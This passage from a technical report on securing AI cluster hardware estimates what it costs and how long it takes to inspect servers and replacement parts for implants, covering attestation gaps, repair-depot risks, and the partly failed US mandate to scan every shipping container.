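| Colossus, if every server arrived between first rack and training | 19 | 5,263 | 658 servers |
| Colossus, second 100,000 GPUs | 92 | 1,087 | 136 servers |
| Colossus 2, January to June 2026 | 153 | 2,157 | 539 compute trays |

Colossus 2 is no longer the largest site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 946 megawatts in November, behind Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 megawatts.

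Rack-scale systems also have more chips to check. NVIDIA describes a 40-rack installation of Vera Rubin, its 2026 generation, with 1,152 GPUs and nearly 20,000 NVIDIA dies (individual pieces of silicon), counting processors and network chips. At the same ratio, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would contain about 1.7 million dies.

Most buyers have more time than xAI allowed itself. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that other large training clusters took around 15 months.

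### How long each inspection takes

*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cornell University, gives two time ranges for the slowest inspection methods. These are computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays, and destructive analysis. The introduction gives "days to weeks per device", while a later section gives "hours to days per part", a difference that matters a great deal to anyone planning a laboratory. The researchers didn't time either method themselves. They call the methods expensive but give no prices.

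The other times in the table are illustrative assumptions. The last column shows what one team or machine could finish in 122 days.

| Inspection | Time | Basis | Capacity in 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attestation | 5 minutes, on all servers at once | assumed | the whole fleet |
| Opening a server and comparing it with photographs | 1 hour for two people | assumed, weekday shifts of 8 hours | about 700 servers |
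| Automated X-ray of a server's boards | 4 hours | assumed, running without pause | 732 servers |
| CT or destructive analysis, fast case | 1 day per part | within Thummala and colleagues' ranges | 122 parts |
| CT or destructive analysis, slow case | 1 week per part | within Thummala and colleagues' ranges | 17 parts |

The slow methods can't screen a whole fleet, but they may still delay its deployment because they are needed to resolve alarms from faster tests. X-raying all 12,500 servers with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 125 clean ones for further examination. If each alarm concerned only one part and took a laboratory team a week to resolve, the buyer would need eight teams to clear them all within the 122 days.

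Thummala and colleagues propose a faster test to fill the gap between functional checks and laboratory analysis. An instrument records how much power a chip draws while it runs a fixed task. A machine-learning model, trained only on recordings of unaltered operation, then flags unusual recordings. In a trial on a small microcontroller, capturing 2,000 recordings took minutes, and the model flagged 93.2% of the recordings of altered operation at a false alarm rate of 1%.

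At an assumed five minutes each, one station could test 12,500 BMCs with this method in about 43 days. But a buyer can't yet use the 93.2% as the sensitivity in the formula for d. All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so the experiment didn't test whether normal differences between chips would cause false alarms. Every alteration tested was a change to firmware, including the one labelled a hardware Trojan. A model trained on one type of chip doesn't work on another, and a firmware update may require new training.

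The model detected nearly all the recordings with an added delay but only 53% of those in which the firmware changed one bit of the encrypted output. It missed a hidden backdoor command completely, because the test task never used that command. Thummala and colleagues call this result chance level, but practically every backdoor recording scored as more normal than the clean ones, which wouldn't happen by chance. Something besides tampering may have shifted the readings and could have affected the other results too.

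### What one scanner can cover

An X-ray scanner running continuously, at four hours a server, covers 732 servers in 122 days, or 5.9% of the delivery. With a perfect test, the probability d of finding at least one altered server is about 95% if 50 are altered and 6% if one is. The next table varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Change from the base case | Servers scanned | d, k = 50 | d, k = 5 | d, k = 1 |
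|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 732 | 95% | 26% | 5.9% |
| The X-ray reveals half of alterations (s = 0.5) | 732 | 77% | 14% | 2.9% |
| One eight-hour shift on weekdays | 174 | 50% | 7% | 1.4% |
| Only 19 days available | 114 | 37% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| One hour a server | 2,928 | over 99.9% | 74% | 23% |
| 15-month build | about 2,740 | over 99.9% | 71% | 22% |
| Ten scanners | 7,320 | over 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

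A scanner staffed only during weekday working hours does less than a quarter of the work of one that runs around the clock, and breakdowns would reduce that further. Access to servers matters even more than staffing. The base case assumes that servers are available from the first day, which might be true at an integrator but would not be in an empty data hall. For a scanner on site, the 19-day row may be more realistic.

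X-raying every server as it arrived, at four hours each, would take 18 scanners if 102 servers arrived a day, or 110 scanners if 658 did. At Colossus 2's rate, with four hours for each compute tray, it would take about 90 scanners.

One scanner does have time to inspect the machines that matter most. Scanning all 100 storage and management servers in the earlier illustrative cluster would take 400 hours, or about 17 days, which fits even the 19-day schedule if those servers arrive first. If one of them were altered and the test were perfect, d would be 100% instead of 0.9%.

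### What a day's delay costs

Suppose an hour of one GPU's time is worth $2. A day of the whole cluster's time is then worth 100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million.

The cost of Colossus 2 provides a rough check. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35.8 billion for at least 440,000 GPUs, or about $8.1 billion per 100,000. Spread over an assumed five years, that is about $4.5 million a day. The agreement is partly luck, since Epoch AI's figure includes buildings and is for GPUs newer than the H100.

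The $4.8 million figure is also based on the assumption that every GPU would otherwise be earning its full price. In *GTC 2026 recap*, Lockwood (2026) scorns a similar assumption in revenue claims by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Microsoft got its first GB200 racks running in October 2024, but OpenAI released no model trained on such racks until December 2025 at the earliest. Lockwood infers that the newest GPUs take about a year to begin generating revenue. If only half the GPUs were busy, the day would be worth $2.4 million. Delay still costs money even if revenue starts slowly, because a day lost at the start may postpone everything that follows by a day.

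If the rest of the cluster can start work, inspection takes computing time only from the servers being inspected. A server that spends a day with the inspectors loses 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $384 of computing, so a sample of 732 servers loses about $280,000. Kennedy describes Colossus as groups of 512 GPUs. If one missing server idled its whole group, the loss would be nearly $25,000 a day, so the operator should have spares ready to replace it.

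Delay becomes very expensive when servers arrive faster than inspectors can clear them. Suppose a buyer X-rays all 12,500 servers but has only ten scanners, which clear 60 servers a day while 102 arrive. The last server leaves the queue 86 days after the build should have ended. Even if each server starts work as soon as it clears, the average wait is 43 days, which costs about $207 million. Eight more scanners, at an assumed $1 million each, would remove the queue for $8 million.

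### A cost for the whole programme

The total cost is n times the cost of inspecting one server, plus the cost of equipment and of any delay to the rest of the cluster. The figures below are illustrative. They assume that labour costs $100 an hour and that an X-ray takes more handling, because staff have to remove and refit the cooling blocks.

| Cost per server | Opening and comparing | X-ray |
|---|---|---|
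| Labour | 2 hours: $200 | 6 hours: $600 |
| Expected handling damage | 0.5% chance of a $20,000 repair: $100 | 1% chance of a $50,000 repair: $500 |
| Lost computing | 4 hours: $64 | 24 hours: $384 |
| Total | $364 | $1,484 |

Adding $1 million for each scanner gives the cost of several plans, if none of them delays the rest of the cluster.

| Plan | Scanners | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open all 12,500 servers | none | $4.6 million |
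| X-ray 732 | 1 | $2.1 million |
| X-ray 5,634 | 8 | $16.4 million |
| X-ray all 12,500 | 18 | $36.6 million |

At an assumed $300,000 per server, the delivery costs $3.75 billion, so X-raying everything would add about 1%. Holding the delivery for eight days would cost slightly more than the X-rays.

Finding enough technicians might be harder than finding the money. Six hours of labour on each of 12,500 servers is 75,000 hours, enough to occupy about 108 technicians on weekday shifts throughout the build. They would need enough skill to refit a cooling block without damaging a GPU. If they damaged 5% of the servers instead of 1%, X-raying the whole delivery would cost $25 million more.

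Mistakes can cost more with newer hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* gives an estimated price of $5 million to $7.8 million for a 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack. Dividing that among the rack's 18 compute trays gives roughly $280,000 to $430,000 for each tray a technician lifts out, though some of the price is for the rack's other equipment.

Whether the larger samples are worth the money depends on the threat. With a perfect test and five altered servers, increasing the number of X-rays from 732 to 5,634 raises d from 26% to 95% and costs about $14 million more. If an undetected implant would cost the buyer $350 million, as in the earlier example, and detection would prevent the whole loss, the extra X-rays pay for themselves when the chance of such an attack is above about 6%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. The calculation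 assumes that the implant shows up on an X-ray.

### At the integrator or on site

Integrators such as Supermicro already test racks before delivery. These tests check that a rack works and don't look for implants, but an inspector on the test floor could also photograph and X-ray boards before anyone fits the cooling blocks. The integrator could then remove any board that failed inspection before it became part of a cluster.

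The pace is no slower at the integrator's factory. Supermicro claims it can build up to 3,000 racks a month, 2,000 of them liquid-cooled. At the liquid-cooled rate, the 1,389 racks of a 100,000-GPU cluster would take about three weeks. Nvidia reported industry-wide output of about 1,000 GB300 racks a week on its August 27, 2025 earnings call (AllMind, *Q2 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*; date from Alpha Spread, *Q2-2026 Earnings Call*, 2025), enough to fill the same cluster in about ten days. An integrator that agreed to X-ray every tray would need many scanners or a slower line, and would presumably pass on the cost.

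A buyer also has to choose which factory to inspect. NVIDIA counts more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries in the Vera Rubin supply chain, too many for one customer's inspectors to cover. The last integrator is a more practical place to check, though there may be more than one. Lockwood's notes on Colossus name both Supermicro and Dell, but Lockwood could not establish what either company did in the build.

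Thummala and colleagues think screening at the end of manufacturing gives the broadest coverage, but they consider the buyer's receiving dock the most practical place for many organisations, because buyers often can't get access any earlier. Inspection there also covers tampering in transit, such as the NSA's.

Suppose the integrator X-rays all 12,500 servers with s = 0.8. If five already carry implants, d is over 99.9%, but if an attacker instead alters five in a warehouse on the way to Memphis, d is zero. Testing a random sample of 732 on site in the same way has a 21% chance of finding at least one of the five in either case. Doing both costs more, but the on-site inspectors could compare each selected server with its X-ray from the integrator, which would make a new component much easier to spot. The buyer should keep its own copies of the images so that nobody at the supplier can replace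 them.

### Liquid cooling, warranties and the order of work

Liquid cooling makes some parts harder to inspect than others. Kennedy describes Colossus servers with cooling blocks over the GPUs, the CPUs and four switch chips. The blocks obstruct cameras and X-rays, as heatsinks do. Fans cool the memory, network adapters and BMCs, so an inspector can see these parts after opening the server.

Undoing the liquid connections takes little time. According to Kennedy, technicians can do it with one hand and pull out a tray while the rest of the server stays in the rack. Removing a cooling block is slower and riskier, because a poor refit can leave a GPU overheating or a joint leaking. In the newest systems, cooling blocks cover more of the parts. Particle's *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt*, a news summary, calls Vera Rubin Nvidia's first fully liquid-cooled system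 and says a rack weighs nearly two tons. At that weight, staff would have to bring individual trays to a scanner, not whole racks.

The same work could jeopardise a warranty. Thummala and colleagues list avoiding this risk as an advantage of their power test. For the other methods, the purchase contract should settle who may open a tray or remove a cooling block, and who pays if a GPU fails a month later. The supplier might insist that its own technicians do the work. That would simplify a warranty claim, but the buyer's inspectors would still need to keep custody of the selected servers.

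Much of the inspection can run alongside installation. Staff can open servers while a rack waits for power and coolant, and attestation can begin as soon as the rack has power. X-rays that require removing a cooling block are best done before anyone connects the coolant. After training begins, every inspection competes with it for server time. Kennedy couldn't open a server at Colossus because all the servers were running training jobs.

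Working in parallel means some servers run before inspectors finish checking the rest. The operator can limit the risk by keeping each hall on its own management network until its checks are complete. If inspectors found an implant in the third of four halls, the operator could stop only that hall, at a cost of $1.2 million a day, while they examined it. With one shared network, the implant might already have reached the other halls, and the operator would have reason to stop all four.

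## Repairs during a training run: checking parts that come back

A clean inspection result describes a server only on the day of the inspection. After training starts, technicians open servers again to fix faults, and the replacement parts may have been handled by as many people as the original delivery. A clean result therefore goes out of date sooner when hardware fails more often. The best-known public figures on hardware failures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, a language model released in 2024.

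### How often hardware fails

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions to a training job over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades, and the other 419 were unexpected. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72, software bugs caused 54, and network switches or cables caused 35. The paper gives the 148 as 30.1% of unexpected interruptions, but the correct figure is 35.3%, so the counts are safer to use than the percentages.

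Meta's paper rounds the size of its cluster to 16K GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a smaller cluster in South Korea, lists Meta's cluster at up to 16,384. At that size, the 220 GPU and memory faults amount to a yearly rate of about 9.1% of GPUs, or 25 faults a day in a cluster of 100,000. If the faults occurred at random and each led to a replacement, technicians would open about 52% of the eight-GPU servers within a year.

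Meta has since reported 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs, down from about 3.8 for Llama 3 (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). GPU memory had become the largest cause, with 155 interruptions, while faulty GPUs caused 50. Another 122 came from "PCIe devices", which included drives with a firmware bug and some GPUs. The table assumes eight GPUs per server.

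| Faults counted | Share of GPUs per year | Per day in a 100,000-GPU cluster | Servers affected within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GPU and memory | 9.1% | 25 | 52% |
| Meta's 2026 figures, GPU and memory | 3.2% | 9 | 22% |
| Meta's 2026 figures, with all PCIe faults added | 5.1% | 14 | 33% |

Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, but their own rate of 2.3 would give one about every 50 minutes. Neither figure is a count of repairs.

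Newer GPUs may not be more reliable. Lablup recorded ten GPU errors in 55 days among 504 of Nvidia's B200s, or about 13% of GPUs a year. Ten errors are too few for a precise rate. Half were faults in the links between GPUs, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Meta's.

Switches fail less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba, in which 0.051% of the switches connecting servers had critical errors or crashes each month. At that rate, the 3,900 switches assumed earlier for a large cluster would have about two such failures a month.

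### Why 52% is an upper bound

Many faults that stop a job don't require a new part. An error may crash one program and leave the GPU usable. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. For Lablup's ten errors, the recommended first response was to restart the program in two cases, reset the GPU in six and reboot the server in two. The operators replaced some hardware during the campaign, but not for every error.

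The number of memory faults in particular overstates the number of GPUs replaced, because GPU memory has spare rows that the GPU can use in place of rows that fail. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, a GPU with faulty main memory qualifies for return only when this repair fails and a diagnostic program confirms the failure. The repair can fail when a section of memory has already used eight replacement rows, when a replaced row fails again, or after 512 replacements in total. Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, can also switch to a spare memory channel if one is available.

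Faults also tend to recur on the same machines, so they affect fewer servers than random faults would. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose operator found that machines with past failures were more likely to fail again, even after repair. The operator now excludes them before large training runs.

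The 52% is an upper bound only for GPU replacements after these 220 faults. The Llama 3 table lists another 69 interruptions from other GPU problems and from server parts such as network adapters, drives and power supplies. If all of these also led technicians to open a server, the share would rise to about 61%. Duplicated fans and power supplies can also fail without interrupting the run and still need replacing. Exxact's *GPU Hardware Failure*, a server builder's summary of support cases, includes GPUs that worked again after somebody opened the server and reseated them, without replacing any parts.

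A better measure would be the number of parts sent for repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If those are percentages of servers, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have 250 to 625 failures a month. An operator could get a much better number from its own maintenance records.

### When a clean result expires

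A server's clean result remains useful until somebody opens the server or changes its firmware outside the operator's control. If technicians open each server r times a year on average, at random, the share still unopened after t years is e^(−rt). At the Llama 3 fault rate, r is about 0.73 if every fault leads to a repair, and the operator would lose 16% of its clean results in 90 days and half in less than a year. At Meta's 2026 rate for GPU and memory faults, r is about 0.25, and half the results would last more than two and a half years.

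A few altered parts could do much more damage than these averages suggest. Suppose one replacement in 10,000 carries an implant. With 9,080 replacements a year, the chance that at least one altered part enters the cluster that year is 60%. With 3,170, it is still 27%. An acceptance inspection with d = 95% can't find any of these parts, because they arrive after it.

Inspecting each part when it arrives and each server when a repair ends is better than re-inspecting the whole fleet every year. Yearly inspections would waste work on servers that nobody had touched, while an altered part fitted the day after an inspection might run for a year before anyone checked it. The operator needs a record for each part as well as each server, since replacing one GPU module doesn't invalidate the history of a power supply. But anyone working on an open server could reach many parts, so the record should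 show which covers the technician removed.

### From a failed GPU to its replacement

Diagnosing a fault can move parts between servers before anything leaves the building. NVIDIA's *RMA Process* (2023), an older guide for GPU cards, asks customers to run diagnostic software, check the power cables, and remove and refit the card. If possible, they should also try a good card in the same server and the suspect card in a different one. Swapping cards is a sensible way to find the fault, but it can invalidate the inspection records of both servers.

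Customers who follow the guide also send log files to the vendor. These can contain system messages and details of the server's configuration, so information may reach the vendor even if the customer keeps the failed part. An operator should review the logs before sending them.

Removing the part takes more work in an eight-GPU server. Dell's instructions for replacing an H100 are to pull out the GPU tray, take off its cover and unscrew the GPU and heatsink as a single module. The replacement presumably arrives with its heatsink attached, which hides most of the GPU. In other cases the vendor exchanges more than the failed chip. A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Nvidia DGX A100 8 GPU* describes a replacement tray, a technician's visit and a prepaid parcel for returning the faulty tray. This is only an anecdote, but if one bad GPU leads to an exchange of all eight, the inspector has eight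 new GPUs to check.

The operator loses custody of a failed part when it hands the part to a carrier. The carrier takes it to a depot, where the vendor's staff may test or repair it. Nvidia's guide lists reproducing the failure and finding its cause among the aims of the return process, so staff will probably power up the part and examine it closely. If they repair it, the vendor might put it into stock and later send it to another customer. Unless the contract promises new parts, the operator should assume that its own replacement may be a repaired part that has spent, say, a year in another customer's server.

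The data that leaves with a part depends on the part's memory. A GPU's main memory loses its contents without power, but drives keep theirs. BMCs and network adapters also keep firmware and settings, which could include passwords or keys. Encryption protects a drive's data if the key is stored elsewhere. An operator can erase a working drive before shipping it, but may not be able to erase a failed one. In the Nvidia forum thread *Questions*, apparently about a small personal machine, a reply offers to wipe the drive after Nvidia receives the unit, so the data would still be on the drive during shipping.

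Under NVIDIA's support terms for its own DGX servers (NVIDIA, 2023), the company ships a replacement by the next business day after it approves a return, so the replacement may be on its way before the failed part leaves. This speed helps the customer, but it also gives an attacker a single parcel with a known destination. Altering that parcel is much easier than finding the right server among 12,500.

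### Switches and technicians' visits

Switch replacement works similarly. NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support* terms for network equipment also provide for next-business-day shipping, and the replacement can ship before the failed unit comes back. The failed switch may then sit in the operator's storeroom with its settings, administrator accounts and encryption keys still on it. Staff should erase the switch if it still works, and otherwise remove and destroy its storage. Only about two switches may fail each month, so it makes sense to inspect every replacement fully.

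During a technician's visit, the server stays in the building, but an outsider may have access to its internal parts. Operators can't always avoid this. Lenovo's *GPU board assembly replacement* page reserves the job for trained technicians. NVIDIA lists only power supply modules, their management module and one type of drive as parts that customers can replace themselves in its rack-scale GB200 system, and says to use only replacements from NVIDIA.

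A second person should therefore watch the work, photograph the server before and after, and count the parts going in and out. The technician's laptop should not connect to the shared management network. If the technician needs diagnostic software, the operator can run it on a server that staff have disconnected from the cluster. The operator keeps the failed part until somebody has decided what may leave.

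Time pressure makes these precautions easy to skip. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a NIST guide (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), describes a fictional company that rushes to install replacement servers at night and at weekends with help from the seller's technicians. Some of the components are counterfeit, and malware in the servers gives attackers access to the network. The company notices only after installation, when the servers run slowly and contact unfamiliar addresses.

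### Checking a part before it rejoins the cluster

Diamond and colleagues recommend beginning re-verification in quarantine, by testing the device on an isolated network until it passes. A GPU can't run on its own, so staff could fit a replacement into a test server. If they fit it straight into the original server instead, that whole server has to stay in quarantine.

The next check establishes the device's identity. The manufacturer gives the device a secret key and signs a certificate for it. The tester sends the device a fresh challenge, the device signs it with the key, and the tester checks the signature against the certificate. In a server, the key may be stored in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip designed to prevent keys from being copied out.

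A firmware check uses the same idea. The device computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, called a measurement, and signs it together with a random number from the tester, so nobody can replay an old answer. The tester compares the fingerprint with the manufacturer's value for that version. Diamond and colleagues did this with Seagate drives, using reference values that the project team received directly. A buyer with no trusted reference can tell whether the firmware has changed since the last check, but not whether it was clean to begin with.

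The tester also compares the server's parts with its platform certificate, a signed list that the manufacturer ties to that server. The comparison fails if an H100 has a new serial number or a drive is missing. It also fails after every honest repair unless somebody updates the list.

Diamond and colleagues tried several ways to update a server's parts list. The owner can issue a "delta" certificate that records the change and refers to the original certificate. In Intel's system, the administrator uploads the new configuration and receives new certificates. For Dell servers, Dell's technicians create a new list with special tools, and Dell signs it. This is convenient, but a technician who brought an altered part could add it to the new list, and Dell's signature would make the part look legitimate.

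The operator should get the replacement's serial number from the vendor through a separate channel before it arrives. One employee can check the part against that number, and another can approve the certificate update. This prevents the person who supplies the part from also deciding what the records should contain, though it doesn't prove that the part is clean.

The operator next checks the part physically. If the vendor repairs and returns the same part, the operator can compare it with photographs, X-rays and a precise weight recorded before it left. Comparing the part with its own earlier records avoids false alarms from legitimate board revisions. The depot's record should explain any new solder or component. If the vendor sends a different part, the operator can compare it with several spares of the same version that it already holds, although the replacement and the spares could share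 an alteration made at the factory.

Finally, staff can install a known firmware version, repeat the measurements and release the server. NVIDIA's management software can upgrade and verify firmware on compute trays and switches in its GB300 racks, so the firmware work doesn't have to be manual. The new measurements become the reference for later checks.

### What attestation misses

As the first section noted, attestation doesn't reveal an added component that contributes nothing to the attestation report. Diamond and colleagues explicitly exclude protections that a customer can't verify electronically. The table follows from how the checks work.

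| Change | Would the electronic checks reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Somebody swaps a listed part for one with a different identity | Yes, if the list is correct |
| Somebody changes firmware that the device measures | Yes, if the reference is trustworthy |
| Somebody changes firmware that no check measures | No |
| Somebody adds a component that leaves every identity and firmware measurement unchanged | No |
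| A genuine replacement arrives with such a component already attached | No, even after a correct update to the list |

The last two rows matter most for repairs, because a depot could return a genuine motherboard with its original TPM, correct firmware and one extra component. Only a physical check, or perhaps unusual behaviour after installation, could reveal the extra component.

The NIST project also gives no value for the sensitivity, s. To test whether the tools noticed a mismatch, Diamond and colleagues supplied one device with another device's records and changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer. Both machines failed verification, as expected. But these are the easy cases in the first row of the table, and they state that their analysis was not a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. They also used ordinary servers, without the eight-GPU boards of an AI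 cluster.

### Choosing a policy for returns

Operators can combine several policies, which differ in whether they protect data on the way out or hardware on the way in.

| Policy | Main benefit | What it doesn't prevent | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never accept repaired units | Avoids parts altered at a repair depot | Tampering with new replacements | New parts, lost warranty value, waits for stock |
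| Destroy failed parts | Keeps data from leaving | Implants in incoming parts | Retention fees or lost exchange credit |
| Keep sealed spares | Avoids urgent shipments to a known address | Tampering before the spares arrived, or by insiders | Capital, secure storage, ageing stock |
| Inspect every incoming part | Catches any alteration the tests can reveal | Alterations in a blind spot | Labour, equipment, parts waiting |
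| Inspect a sample | Can reveal widespread tampering cheaply | Most attacks using one part | Some labour and equipment |

A ban on repaired units protects less than it seems to, because someone could still intercept a new GPU shipped overnight to a named customer. The best argument for the ban may be reliability, given the BlueLM operator's experience with repaired machines.

Failed parts may contain sensitive data, which is a clearer reason to destroy them. NVIDIA sells a "media retention" service that lets customers keep eligible components for this reason. Its *Media Retention Services* datasheet (2020) describes one version for drives and a broader one for other media. Without such a contract, the operator might have to pay to replace each part it keeps. At an assumed $30,000 per GPU, 3,170 replacements a year would cost $95 million. By keeping the parts, the operator would also lose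 the vendor's analysis of the faults. But its laboratory could cut open some of the failed chips at no extra hardware cost, which might reveal an alteration shared by the whole product line.

If the operator keeps sealed spares, it can inspect replacements before it needs them. It can buy the spares with the original delivery and choose them at random afterwards, so that an attacker can't tell which units will become spares. NVIDIA sells an on-site spares programme, which may also satisfy the requirement to use NVIDIA's own replacements. Training teams already keep spares to limit downtime. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run with four for 60. At those ratios, 12,500 servers would need 625 to 833 spares, although a large cluster could probably manage with proportionally fewer because its daily number of faults varies less relative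 to its size.

Spares also let a training run continue while incoming parts are quarantined. In Lablup's cluster, repaired servers once couldn't rejoin because nobody had renewed their GPU licences, and restarts failed for hours because too few servers were available. Without spares, a security check could cause the same delay. Quarantining nine GPUs a day for a week each ties up about 61 GPUs, worth $1.8 million at the assumed price. If the vendor exchanges whole trays, the figure is eight times higher.

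Inspecting every incoming part is realistic because there are few of them. At the previous section's estimate of $1,484 per server for X-ray inspection, checking 3,170 parts would cost about $4.7 million a year, plus $2 million for two scanners. This estimate is probably too high, because individual GPU modules should take less time to inspect than whole servers.

Sampling works badly against an attacker who needs only one altered part. With s = 0.8, inspecting every incoming part gives d = 80% for a single altered part, while inspecting a random fifth gives 16%. Sampling would save about $3.8 million a year, not counting scanners. If an undetected implant would cost $350 million, as in the earlier example, full inspection is worth the extra money once the chance of an attack through repairs exceeds about 1.7% a year.

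An operator that can't afford full inspection should at least check every replacement switch, storage server and management server, and a sample of the other replacement parts. It should choose the sample only after the parts arrive, as with the original delivery.

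## The US law to scan every shipping container

Full inspection is much harder for millions of units than for a cluster's replacement parts. In 2007, the US Congress required that by July 2012 every shipping container entering the country by sea, about 10 million a year, be scanned before it left a foreign port. In fiscal year 2024, customs officers took X-ray or gamma-ray images of only about 2% of sea containers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025).

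### How the requirement became law

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress feared that terrorists would hide a nuclear weapon in a shipping container. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, cites studies that put the cost of such an attack on a US port at $58 billion to $1 trillion. One container would be enough (k = 1), so inspectors choosing containers at random would have to check nearly all of them to be almost sure of finding the weapon.

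The SAFE Port Act of October 2006 ordered a pilot at three foreign ports. It also called for scanning all US-bound containers but set no deadline. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*, full deployment would follow only after the Secretary of Homeland Security had found that the technology met conditions such as having a sufficiently low false alarm rate and not significantly slowing trade.

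The 9/11 Commission Act of August 2007 reversed this order. It set a deadline of July 1, 2012, and turned the earlier preconditions into possible reasons for delay. Congress passed it two months before the pilot began, so it set the deadline before it had any results.

Under the 2007 text, a container can't enter the United States unless it has been scanned at a foreign port with both radiation detectors and imaging equipment. The two tests complement each other because shielding that hides radioactive material from a detector may show up in an image. The act didn't specify who would do the scanning or pay for it.

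The Secretary can postpone the deadline by two years after certifying to Congress that at least two of these six conditions exist:

- Suitable scanning systems aren't available to buy and install.
- Their false alarm rate is too high for use in the supply chain.
- Ports overseas can't buy, install or operate them, for example because of a port's layout.
- They won't work with existing systems where they need to.
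- Using them would significantly affect trade capacity and the flow of cargo.
- They don't adequately alert staff to suspicious cargo automatically.

The Secretary can renew the extension every two years, any number of times. The department that has to carry out the mandate therefore also decides whether it can. Several of the conditions for an extension depend on what manufacturers sell and what foreign ports will accept, so they could persist for decades even if the department tried hard.

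### What happened at the pilot ports

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran the pilot with the Department of Energy. Seven ports agreed to take part, but only five had scanned any containers by June 2009. The table gives GAO's figures for imaging. The rates for radiation detection were the same or up to two percentage points lower.

| Port | US-bound containers imaged | US-bound containers, fiscal year 2008 | Extent of the pilot |
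|---|---|---|---|
| Qasim, Pakistan | 86% | 29,191 | Continuous from October 2007 |
| Puerto Cortes, Honduras | 78% | 188,438 | Continuous from October 2007 |
| Southampton, UK | 56% | 20,687 | Continuous from October 2007 |
| Busan, South Korea | 5% | 720,582 | One of eight terminals, from March 2009 |
| Hong Kong | 3% | 894,080 | One of nine terminals, for about 16 months |

No port scanned all of its US-bound containers. The three smaller ports scanned between 54% and 86%, counting both tests, while the two large ones never sustained more than 5%. CBP had already judged most of the containers scanned at the large ports to be high risk, so the pilot added little there. Weighting the imaging rates by each port's 2008 traffic gives about 13% for the five ports together.

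Some of the causes were political. Hong Kong's port officials saw no benefit for their own security and thought equipping every terminal would cost too much. Singapore and the United States agreed to drop the pilot in Singapore before it started because they expected it to disrupt a very busy port. The port of Salalah in Oman postponed its part in the pilot without setting a new date. British customs lent 12 officers to Southampton for six months, then withdrew them because the work kept them from other duties, such as looking for drugs.

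Other causes were practical. Containers transferred from one ship to another spend little time on the dock and may be hard to reach. They made up about 50% of US-bound traffic at Hong Kong, 87% at Singapore and 99% at Salalah. Until April 2008, the terminal operator at Southampton paid about $60 per container to truck rail cargo through the scanners. Rain disabled a radiation scanner there and reduced capacity for two weeks, and extreme heat caused problems at Qasim.

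Port officials also worried about radiation from the imaging machines. Hong Kong and Busan therefore let drivers choose whether to pass through them, so a smuggler's driver could have declined.

Because of these gaps, the pilot's better scanning rates overstate the protection it provided. Southampton had stopped scanning rail cargo, so a smuggler could have avoided the imaging machine altogether by sending a container by train. If the 44% of containers that the port missed had been random, the smuggler's container would have had a 56% chance of being scanned. An inspection of AI servers would have the same problem if the server list left out the altered machines.

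Some scanned containers weren't properly inspected, either. Some trucks drove through the machines too fast for a readable image, and CBP officers showed GAO one image that missed a third of the container. These failed scans still count as inspections in a scanning rate, even though their sensitivity, s, may be close to zero.

Scanning itself took three to five minutes per container, or 490,000 to 817,000 hours for the 9.8 million containers of fiscal year 2008. Between 56 and 93 scanning lanes could do the work if they never stopped and containers arrived evenly. CBP's rough estimate was 2,100 lanes, at $9.7 million each. The difference is probably mostly because the containers came from 611 ports, and each port would need its own equipment.

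GAO recommended that the department study whether full scanning was feasible, estimate its cost and compare it with alternatives. GAO's web page for *Supply Chain Security* lists all four recommendations as closed and not implemented. CBP officials explained that they had cut the programme from six ports to one and had no money for the studies.

### The extensions

By 2009, the department was planning an extension for every port in the world. Congress had doubts too. FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans* quotes the report accompanying the department's 2010 budget, which called the goal "not feasible", at least for now.

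Secretary Janet Napolitano granted the first extension in 2012, moving the deadline to July 2014. Her successor, Jeh Johnson, renewed it in May 2014. In a leaked letter quoted in The Loadstar's *US port capacity*, he called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" even in the long term. The clothing trade association AAFA (2014) published a letter in which business groups supported the decision and asked Congress to repeal the mandate. The department granted a third extension in spring 2016, until 2018.

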